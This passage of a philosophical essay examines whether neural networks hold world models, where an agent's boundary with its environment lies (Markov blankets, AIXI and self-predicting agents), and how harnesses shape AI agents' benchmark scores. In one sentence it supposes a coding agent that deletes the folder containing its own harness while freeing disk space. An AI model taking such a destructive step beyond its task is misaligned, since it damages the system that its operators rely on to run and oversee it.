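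They also searched for a formula that would summarise the forces it predicted. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. Four other samples produced four different formulas that also made no physical sense. A comparison system that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

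The test may be harder than it looks. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, just as a heavy ball falls no faster than a light one, so a record of positions reveals little about the planet's mass, whereas the comparison system was given both masses in Newton's formula. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

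*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the failure and looks for its cause in the network's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. The title refers to Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and Newton, who explained them. A network can predict orbits as Kepler did without representing any force. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a differently built network did recover Newton's law from orbital data. So the failure may be specific to this kind of network, and it doesn't show that learning from predictions can never produce such a law.

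Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled games, and checked how they labelled other games. Two games that reach the same board should get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the type Li and colleagues used scored 0.703, and one that had never seen Othello scored 0.708. By this measure, earlier training on 20 million games had not helped the first network. It improved the scores of four other kinds of network, but made all five worse at telling different boards apart.

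The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

Vafa and colleagues' result conflicts less with Li and colleagues' than it seems to. Li and colleagues tested a network on the task it was trained for, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what carried over to a new task. The networks in the later study were also weaker players, choosing a legal move only about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues' probes recovered almost the whole board, but their interventions checked only which moves the network treated as legal. Their network does use its inner board to choose moves, but nobody has shown that it could easily use the same board for anything else.

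### Scoring the states

| Candidate state | Information | Use | Error | Absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Othello network's board | Yes | Yes, for predicting moves | Yes | Mostly |
| The Sokoban agent's planned moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A language model's unspoken "spider" | Yes | Yes, for some tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Places and dates in Llama 2 | Yes | Not shown by probes | Not shown by probes | Not shown by probes |
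| Newtonian force in the orbit network | Not found | No | No | No |

The entries for error rest mainly on mistakes that researchers produced on purpose. That seems fair, since the standard way to show that a bacterium's inner compass can mislead it also uses outside interference, from a bar magnet. Training preserved these states because they helped the network succeed, which also gives them a function in Shea's sense.

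I am least sure that the Othello case meets the condition of absence, because the moves completely determine the board, even though it never appears in the input. The Sokoban agent meets this condition more clearly. Its input includes the whole grid but not the pushes it hasn't made yet, and its behaviour depends on states that stand for those pushes. "Spider" is also a clear case, since the model has to supply the animal before it can give the number of legs. The Sokoban and "spider" states are both strong stand-ins in Clark's sense, and the systems' builders didn't write them in.

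### Whether a patchy model is a model

A critic of the Cartesian picture can accept all of these numbers and still argue that researchers have found scattered regularities, each tied to a task, and that language models have theirs only because people wrote about the world. The Cartesian agent is supposed to have an inner model that it can consult for any purpose. A network that applies one law of gravity to some solar systems and a different law to others has no such model, and it will fail when a situation differs enough from its training.

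The point about human text is the weaker part of this argument. Li and colleagues' network learned from random games and the Sokoban agent from its own play, so neither inherited its states from human writing. For a language model, the text explains where its states came from, which is only a causal influence. Someone who has read about spiders without ever seeing one also owes her beliefs to text. (Whether a network's "spider" state refers to spiders at all is a separate question about meaning.)

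Patchiness is a more serious problem, though how serious depends partly on what counts as a model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves the structure of the thing it maps. The orbit network falls far short of that. Zhu requires only that a model capture the properties that matter for its purpose. By that standard, an inner board that gets some discs wrong but all the legal moves right is a good model for predicting legal moves.

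Defenders can also reply that human models are patchy. The psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found in 1978 that people tend to place Reno east of San Diego, apparently because Nevada is east of California. Reno is actually further west, but nobody concludes from this mistake that these people have no inner map of the United States.

A map with mistakes differs from a collection of memorised routes because correcting Reno's position on the map changes every route through Reno, while memorised routes have to be corrected one by one. The representation claim can be true however many mistakes the map has, but it is hard to defend if there are only routes, because then no single state both stands for Reno and explains what the traveller does about it.

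Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing this. They swapped one item for another, such as "France" for "China", and asked the model for the capital, the language and the continent, among other things. If the model uses a single state to answer all these questions, all the answers should change together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word's vector had been only weakly active, so the model may hold those items in some form that the lens can't read.

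The model has something like a map for countries, and may or may not have one for numbers. Nobody can run the same experiment on a person, so the claim that people's maps are just as patchy is untested. But people seem able to correct their maps. Someone who learns where Reno really is can immediately use the fact to plan a drive or guess the time of sunset. The orbit network received examples of the true forces from thousands of solar systems, but its predictions still didn't follow one law.

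## Where the agent ends and the environment begins

Calling a state internal assumes a boundary between the agent and its environment. The researchers who found a representation of the board in the Othello network and a plan in the Sokoban agent drew that boundary around the trained network and treated the game as the environment. In reinforcement learning, the boundary can often be drawn in several places. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

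The boundary claim is hard to defend if nothing determines where the boundary lies, or if the world can affect an agent other than through its inputs and outputs, such as by damaging it or rewriting its program.

### One learner, several boundaries

A program that learns to play Atari games usually shrinks each screen image before its neural network processes it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, observes that a researcher can count this step as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program runs the same way in either case, but some of the quantities researchers use to analyse it depend on the choice.

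One of them is the Bellman error. Many learning programs estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. If f(s, a) is the estimate for action a in state s, consistency requires it to equal

(Tf)(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ f(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ sets how much weight future rewards get, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The Bellman error is the difference between f and Tf.

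Jiang's smallest example has one action and lasts one step, so only the immediate reward matters. In terms of the Atari program, suppose the screen is equally likely to show either of two pictures that differ only in fine detail. The action earns 1 point after the first picture and 0 after the second. Shrinking makes the pictures identical, so the network predicts 0.5 for both.

If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the environment has two states, worth 1 and 0. The prediction is off by 0.5 in each, so the average squared Bellman error is 0.25. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, there is only one state, and half the time its reward is 1. The correct estimate is then 0.5, so the error is zero.

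A standard performance guarantee also depends on the boundary. Even if the program fits its data as well as it can, the guaranteed minimum average reward is 0.5 with one boundary and −0.5 with the other. The program has only one action, and it earns 0.5 on average with either boundary.

Moving the boundary can also change the optimal policy, because it changes what information the agent can use. At one extreme, the agent sees the entire memory of the computer running the game, including the state of its random number generator. Nothing in the game is then random, and Jiang compares the best policy to an omnipotent agent that knows every chance outcome in advance.

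Such a policy can be useless as a teacher. Suppose there are several rooms, each with two boxes, one of which contains a prize. In some rooms the prize is nearly always in the left box, and in others only half the time. A teacher who can see through the lids wins in every room, so she has no reason to prefer one room to another. A pupil who can't see through them needs to find a room where the prize is nearly always in the left box, and he won't learn which rooms those are by copying her. Jiang proves a result of this kind for programs that learn by imitation.

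The average reward that a fixed policy earns from the start of the game doesn't depend on the boundary, and neither does the behaviour of many learning algorithms. The Atari program also can't tell the two pictures apart with either boundary. Jiang uses facts like this to rewrite the guarantee so that it refers to states only through the estimates the program can make. The new guarantee is 0.5 with either boundary. So the example counts against a single privileged boundary, but not everything about the learner depends on where we draw it.

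### Four conditions and a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the boundary is only one of several choices an observer has to make. They start from an account of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009. On this account, a system has agency if it meets four conditions:

1. Individuality: it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
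2. Source of action: its actions originate in it.
3. Normativity: it has goals or norms.
4. Adaptivity: it steers what it does in the light of those goals.

Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a commitment. They call the four commitments together a reference frame, which is unrelated to the frame problem. Their main example is a thermostat.

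Someone who asks whether a thermostat is an individual must decide what to include. The boundary could enclose only the control circuit, or also the temperature sensor, or even the heater. The physicist Niels Bohr gave a similar example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it.

A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its own fall, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. A thermostat is harder to classify. If an observer considers only the room's temperature and the switch, the decision to heat seems to start in the thermostat. If she also considers the person who set the dial and the engineer who designed the circuit, the decision may seem to start with them.

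Goals are too easy to attribute. An observer could say that a broken thermostat stuck on "20 degrees" has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises formally when researchers try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. They have known since around 2000 that any behaviour fits the hypothesis that the system gets a reward of zero whatever it does. Ruling out that hypothesis requires a further principle, such as a preference for goals that help to explain the behaviour.

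Whether the thermostat adapts depends on what counts as adapting. Its output changes with the temperature, but the rule that connects them never changes.

Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof for later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

### An experiment for finding agents

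Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) for their account of the source of action. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Unlike a list of conditions, this definition can be applied by experiment, by changing how a system's actions affect the world and checking whether its policy adapts.

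Their example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, it has adapted. She can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and see whether it starts aiming away from the cheese.

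The method also distinguishes goals from means. Suppose she changes the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, reaching the right square was only a means to getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would act differently had its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A thermostat alone isn't one either, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

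They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally is not, because it no longer learns. A language model may be an exception, since it can often change what it does when its prompt says that a tool now works differently, even though its weights stay fixed.

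The results depend on which variables the experimenter puts in her model. If she leaves out the cheese, the method labels the mouse's position as its goal. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a common design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions on the advice of another, the critic, which predicts rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the advice and a critic whose goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate, but they reject a third, in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

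### Why relative doesn't mean unreal

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but agency could still be a real property, as speed is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. She has no speed apart from any frame, but both figures are facts about her, because her speed is fixed once the frame is chosen.

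The comparison with velocity is imperfect. Physicists have an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and they know what stays the same in all of them, such as whether two trains collide. We have only fragments of such a theory for agency. Jiang lists some quantities that don't depend on the boundary, and Kenton and colleagues describe what happens to the labels when certain variables are missing. Nobody has a general rule for converting one frame's description of an agent into another's.

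Another difference favours realism about agency. The laws of mechanics work equally well in any frame that moves at a constant velocity, whereas some ways of describing agents predict much better than others. Suppose someone opens a window in winter. An observer who assumes that a working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees will correctly predict that the heater runs for longer. The same assumption about a thermostat whose switch is stuck gives a false prediction. The rock's supposed goal of convincing people that it is a rock predicts nothing that its weight and shape don't. A frame that makes behaviour shorter to describe and easier to predict picks out a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power, which would make the choice much less arbitrary.

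Their argument about adaptivity is the weakest of the four. Two people can agree on everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether to call it adaptive. They have to settle what the word means, but that doesn't change what the thermostat does, just as deciding how many centimetres make someone tall doesn't change anyone's height.

The argument about individuality holds up better, because accurate prediction doesn't always depend on drawing one particular boundary. The system with an actor and a critic can be accurately modeled as one agent or as two. So agency can be real even if there is no single answer to which thing is the agent.

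### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope that statistics can find the boundary without any choice by an observer. Their tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates two other sets, which they call internal and external. Once someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the external variables tells her nothing more about the internal ones:

p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

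The Markov blanket comes from the study of probabilistic networks and took on a larger role in the free-energy principle, a mathematical framework developed by Karl Friston and others. On this framework, living things maintain themselves by minimising a quantity called free energy. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. This is close to a mathematical version of the boundary claim. *Multiscale integration* presents the blanket as a principled account of what does and doesn't belong to a system, and gives a cell's outer membrane as an example. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has such a boundary, often with smaller ones nested inside it.

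A thermostat shows why this doesn't settle the matter. If we leave out the heater, the weather affects the air in the room, the air affects the sensor, and the sensor affects the switch. Given the sensor's reading, the weather provides no further information about the switch, so the sensor is a blanket around the switch. But given the temperature of the air, the weather provides no further information about the sensor or the switch, so the air is a blanket around both. The equation holds for both blankets, so it doesn't determine which one encloses the thermostat.

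Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make a more general criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a scientist's model, like a contour line on a map, whereas a Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world itself. They argue that mathematics alone cannot establish that a Pearl blanket corresponds to a Friston blanket. Using blankets to show where a mind or an organism ends requires extra metaphysical premises, and the conclusion then depends mostly on those premises.

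In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) replies that both kinds of Markov blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings. Likewise, the number 1 is the same whether we consider only whole numbers or all real numbers, although only the real numbers include others between 1 and 2. He adds that the free-energy principle is physics, and that models in physics can be treated as useful fictions. That may answer the charge of confusing two objects, but it removes the hope of an objective boundary. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) also object to the sharp distinction, but because they see a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries.

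Even if Markov blankets are real, there may be too many of them to single out an agent. *On Bayesian mechanics*, which defends the framework, claims that essentially all physical systems have them. If so, having one doesn't distinguish agents from other physical systems. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, another sympathetic account, describes an organism as a "near-infinite regress" of blankets within blankets and calls their boundaries relative and variable.

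*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many of the criticisms apply only to static blankets, which don't describe things that exchange matter with their surroundings well. A blanket that can change over time might well follow a candle flame better than a static one. But it still wouldn't determine which of several nested blankets belongs to the agent.

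### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Even if everyone agrees on where the boundary is, the boundary claim also requires that the world reach the agent only through inputs and outputs. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the clearest example of an agent built on that assumption. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition specifies exactly what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if it started out knowing almost nothing about its world.

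AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, including ones that involve chance. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. Its overall prediction is a weighted sum:

ξ(e₁ … e_t ‖ a₁ … a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(e₁ … e_t ‖ a₁ … a_t)

Here each ν is a possible environment, w_ν is its weight, the a's are AIXI's actions, and the e's are its percepts, which include rewards. As AIXI receives percepts, the environments that predict them well gain weight. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

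The double bar in the formula separates AIXI's percepts, which it predicts, from its actions, which it takes as given and never tries to explain by anything in the world. AIXI can still foresee some kinds of harm. For example, its list of possible environments includes one in which an anvil falls and every later percept is blank. But if a drug would make it press the wrong button for a week, AIXI would still plan as if it will choose the best button all week, because nothing in its environments can change how it chooses.

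AIXI also can't consider an environment that contains an AIXI. It considers only environments generated by computer programs, and no program can do what AIXI does.

### Joint AIXI and the echo

The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions too. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter examine a "joint AIXI" that treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one string that a single process might have produced. Researchers had usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

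Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses about a button are equally likely. In the first, the button pays out and the agent presses it 90% of the time. In the second, it never pays out and the agent presses it 10% of the time. When considering a press, AIXI puts the chance of a payout at 50%, while joint AIXI puts it at 90% because a press is much more likely under the first hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

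They test joint AIXI in what they call the simplest possible environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI is certain to learn this. Suppose it starts by giving a weight of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that the reward always matches the choice. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of matching rewards then never falls below one in a thousand, however long the sequence gets. This is possible only if the probability it gives to the next reward matching its choice approaches one.

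Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the whole record of echoes shrinks to zero, even though the pattern is simple. Roughly, this can happen because joint AIXI also weights its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions, so a hypothesis that is wrong about the echo can make up for it by predicting the actions well.

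In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, and no computer program could produce the sequence that causes the failure. Wyeth and Hutter allow such sequences because AIXI-like agents aren't computable either, so an agent's actions needn't fit any of its own hypotheses.

A small change, normalising the probabilities joint AIXI uses, fixes part of the problem. These probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. For example, joint AIXI might give 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, leaving 0.3 unassigned. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, giving about 0.86 and 0.14. The agent then eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment that a program can generate, whatever the actions are.

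Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure. So its predictions can go wrong in principle, but nobody has shown whether it would behave badly in a reasonable environment.

### Agents that predict themselves

An earlier repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, which would make any definite answer wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such cases. If it predicts 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle's odds are correct.

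Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this device to define a version of AIXI that can consider worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is excellent and perhaps underrated. A program that keeps revising its answers can approximate one such oracle, so in principle one could build an agent that gets closer to this version of AIXI the longer it runs. But the theory assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

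Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on this work in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent and its surroundings. An agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among those it considers, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents are predicting one another. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet it while still allowing for every computable universe.

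Self-prediction can change what an agent decides. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes its twin's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting yields more whatever the twin does. An agent that thinks its twin will match its choice with probability m expects 3m from cooperating and 5 − 4m from defecting, so it cooperates if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this argument for cooperating, because neither choice causes the other.

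Meulemans and colleagues also show that a preference for simple universes favours those with similar agents, because two agents that share most of their program take less space to describe. They connect this to current AI systems built on models that predict actions and percepts together. A language model can predict the next word of a transcript whether an agent wrote that word or a tool returned it, so at that level its predictions don't sharply separate the model from its environment.

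These agents still have an interface, because they exchange actions and percepts with everything else. But their own behaviour is no longer assumed to be exempt from the laws that govern the rest of the world.

### What this costs the boundary claim

The drawbacks of drawing a boundary between agent and environment depend on whether the boundary is meant to describe what agents are, explain their behaviour, or make them simpler to design.

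| Result | What agents are | Explanation | Design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One learner has several possible boundaries | No single line is privileged | An explanation must say which line it uses | Low cost, but a teacher and a learner with different boundaries can fail |
| Agency depends on a frame | "The agent" may have no unique answer | Low cost, since predictions can favour some frames | None, since designers choose a frame anyway |
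| Markov blankets are common and nested | They don't supply the missing line | They help where one blanket stands out | They remain a useful tool |
| AIXI can't represent changes to how it chooses | Its separation from the world is false of any physical agent | High cost when something alters the agent | High cost when an agent can alter itself |
| Joint AIXI and reflective oracles | An agent can have an interface and still be part of the world | They can explain choices that depend on self-prediction | Dropping the separation loses guarantees or needs idealised devices |

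Strictly, the boundary claim is false of every real machine, because someone can always unplug it. That matters little when the claim is only meant to explain a particular piece of behaviour. During the ten minutes the coding agent took to fix the leap-year bug, nothing rewrote its program, and we leave out nothing important by treating it as separate from the code it was editing. But suppose someone asks the same agent to free up disk space, and it deletes the folder that contains its own harness. We can't explain why the run stopped if we treat the agent as separate from the disk.

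The separation has advantages for a designer. Wyeth and Hutter say that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to keep actions apart from percepts. They also discuss the opposite extreme, a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the computer that runs its world. This model seems to capture every way the world could alter an agent, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

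## Which parts of a deployed AI system are the agent

A coding agent that deletes the folder containing its own harness has damaged either itself or its surroundings, depending on which parts of the system are the agent. Most of the intelligence comes from the trained network, which makes it the obvious candidate, but the network carries out only one of the steps in each turn.

### One turn of a coding agent

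Suppose the agent has rewritten the faulty date function and is about to check its work. The next turn might go like this:

| Step | In the repair | Where it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assemble the prompt | Software joins the standing instructions, the list of tools, the programmer's request, the record of earlier turns and any saved notes. | Harness |
| Produce output | The model writes a request to run the billing tests. | Trained network |
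| Check the request | Software finds the tool's name in the text and checks that the agent has permission to use it. | Harness |
| Run the tool | The computer runs the tests, and one fails. | Tools |
| Return the result | Software adds the error message to the record. | Harness |
| Store a memory | Software saves a note that the model wrote, such as "billing tests fail unless the clock is on London time". | Harness and disk |
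| Continue or stop | Software starts another turn, unless the model has asked for no more tools or the run has reached its limit. | Harness |

Even the output depends partly on software outside the network. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and ordinary software picks one, often partly at random, and feeds it back in. The network's adjustable values don't change during the repair, so anything it carries from one turn to the next has to be in the record or the notes. (Servers keep some intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute them from the same text.) According to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025), the prompt typically includes a statement of what the agent is and what its objectives are, so the agent's description of itself also comes from outside the network.

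Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, conclude that the word "agent" is largely a facade when applied to language models. They suggest thinking of a language model as a pattern-completing component of a larger computational system. That seems a fair description of the model, but the larger system could still be an agent, just as a person is an agent even though their visual cortex is only a component.

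### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* uses "Cartesian cut" to mean the line between network and harness, with no claim about minds. An agent has a strong cut if the harness contains the rules for permissions, retries, memory and stopping, and the network receives information about them only when the harness writes it into the prompt. Whether the cut is strong doesn't depend on how engineers trained the network.

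In an animal's brain, the parts that predict are closely tied to the parts that move muscles and store memories, with no line between them. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep the body upright and breathing, and circuits that evolved later adjust the older ones without replacing them. Prediction evolved because it improved control. Engineers built language-model agents in the opposite order, first training a network to predict text and then adding software that turns its text into actions.

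The cut has advantages. A published bug fix is what worked after somebody tried several things, so a network trained on such text begins with the results of other people's trial and error. The harness can pass arithmetic to a calculator and code to an interpreter, which are more reliable than the network at those jobs. Developers can also log every request, block dangerous tools and confine the agent to a sealed-off part of the computer.

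The main drawback of connecting a network to a harness is that everything has to pass between them as text. If the network is unsure whether a deletion is safe, the harness can't act on that doubt unless the network puts it into words. Small changes to the format of a prompt or tool description can change the agent's behaviour even when the task stays the same. A system may therefore look weak only because someone connected it badly, and a minor fix to the harness can reveal abilities that nobody tested for. The network's written reasoning can also mislead, because it may not be what produced the action.

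*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes three ways to design AI systems, which differ in where they put control:

- Bounded services leave the power to act with people. The system would suggest a new date function and the programmer would install it. People may come to approve whatever the system suggests, however.
- Cartesian agents, the usual kind today, combine a trained network with an engineered harness.
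- Integrated agents would learn for themselves when to stop, what to remember and how to recover from mistakes. They should cope better with the unexpected, but they would be harder to inspect and restrain.

The paper predicts that agents will become more integrated, because companies increasingly train networks on the results of using tools, and the networks then learn behaviour that the harness used to enforce. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes the opposite trend, in which memory, skills and rules for communication move out of the network into files and software that people can inspect and reuse. Both can happen in one product. For example, a network might learn when to write a note, while the note is stored on disk.

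The parts that control an agent's behaviour differ between systems, and an update can change which parts those are. A trained network that has learned when to stop is a better candidate for being the whole agent than one that a line of code stops after fifty turns.

### One model with two scores

The harness can greatly affect what a model achieves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

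The first, called the Standard harness, is the same minimal interface for every company's models. The model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

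| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A model set to do no reasoning should have little private reasoning to preserve, so the way the adapter handles the game's history probably accounts for a good part of the gap. ARC Prize's figures don't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from the effect of handling the history differently.

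OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the benchmark's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

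It isn't obvious which of Astra's two scores measures the agent's ability. If the agent is the network alone, neither does, because a network can't make a move in a game without software around it. If the agent is the network together with its harness, two different agents took the test and their scores don't conflict. As with a thermostat, the agent's boundary is hard to fix because it depends on the observer's frame, but here the choice of boundary affects how to interpret a gap of 37 percentage points between the scores.

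The adapter helps the model by giving it back its own earlier work. That help is one reason to prefer the lower score, but nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter supplies any of the games' rules. Without it, the model is a bit like a person who forgets the reason for each move as soon as she has made it, unless she wrote it down. Her score would be weak evidence of how well she can work out the rules of a game.

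ARC Prize replies that a future general AI ought to manage with visible notes alone, and that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. The first demand is sensible for a system that may have to work with whatever equipment it gets. But a shared harness isn't neutral between models, because it favours those that are good at deciding what to write down, whereas OpenAI trains its models to rely on their reasoning remaining available.

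The harness doesn't fully explain Astra's score either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, far below Astra, although on a different set of games. A company choosing software should look at the score of the combination it will run, while a researcher comparing two models should hold the harness fixed and name it. TNW notes that much of the coverage, including its own, did neither, and compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

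ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third setup that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle fights and a third to predict where the patrols would go, then used them to play. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. If Astra had predicted the patrols inside its network, the prediction would have counted as the model's own work.

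### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it should also count as thinking when it happens outside. Philosophers call this the parity principle. Their example is Tetris, in which a player has to fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit.

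The philosopher Brie Gertler separates this argument about processes from a more contentious one about beliefs. The argument about beliefs compares two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, the man with the failing memory, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. The argument runs roughly as follows:

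1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind.
2. This was a belief because of what it did. The information was there when she needed it and, together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains where she went.
3. The entry in the notebook does the same for Otto.
4. Being outside the skin doesn't by itself stop something from being part of a belief.
5. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the entry was part of that belief.

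An opponent can reject the third premise by saying that Otto believes the address is in the notebook and learns where the museum is by reading it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does. But the step isn't always pointless, because predicting what Otto will do after somebody tears out a page requires mentioning the notebook. Clark and Chalmers could answer that predicting what Inga will do after a head injury requires mentioning her brain, and they do point out that brains also lose abilities temporarily, during sleep or intoxication.

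Clark and Chalmers add conditions so that not every book Otto could consult counts as part of his mind. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) summarises them: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, he can easily get at its information, and he automatically accepts what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers tentatively suggest a fourth condition, that he consciously endorsed the information in the past.

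### The agent's memory file

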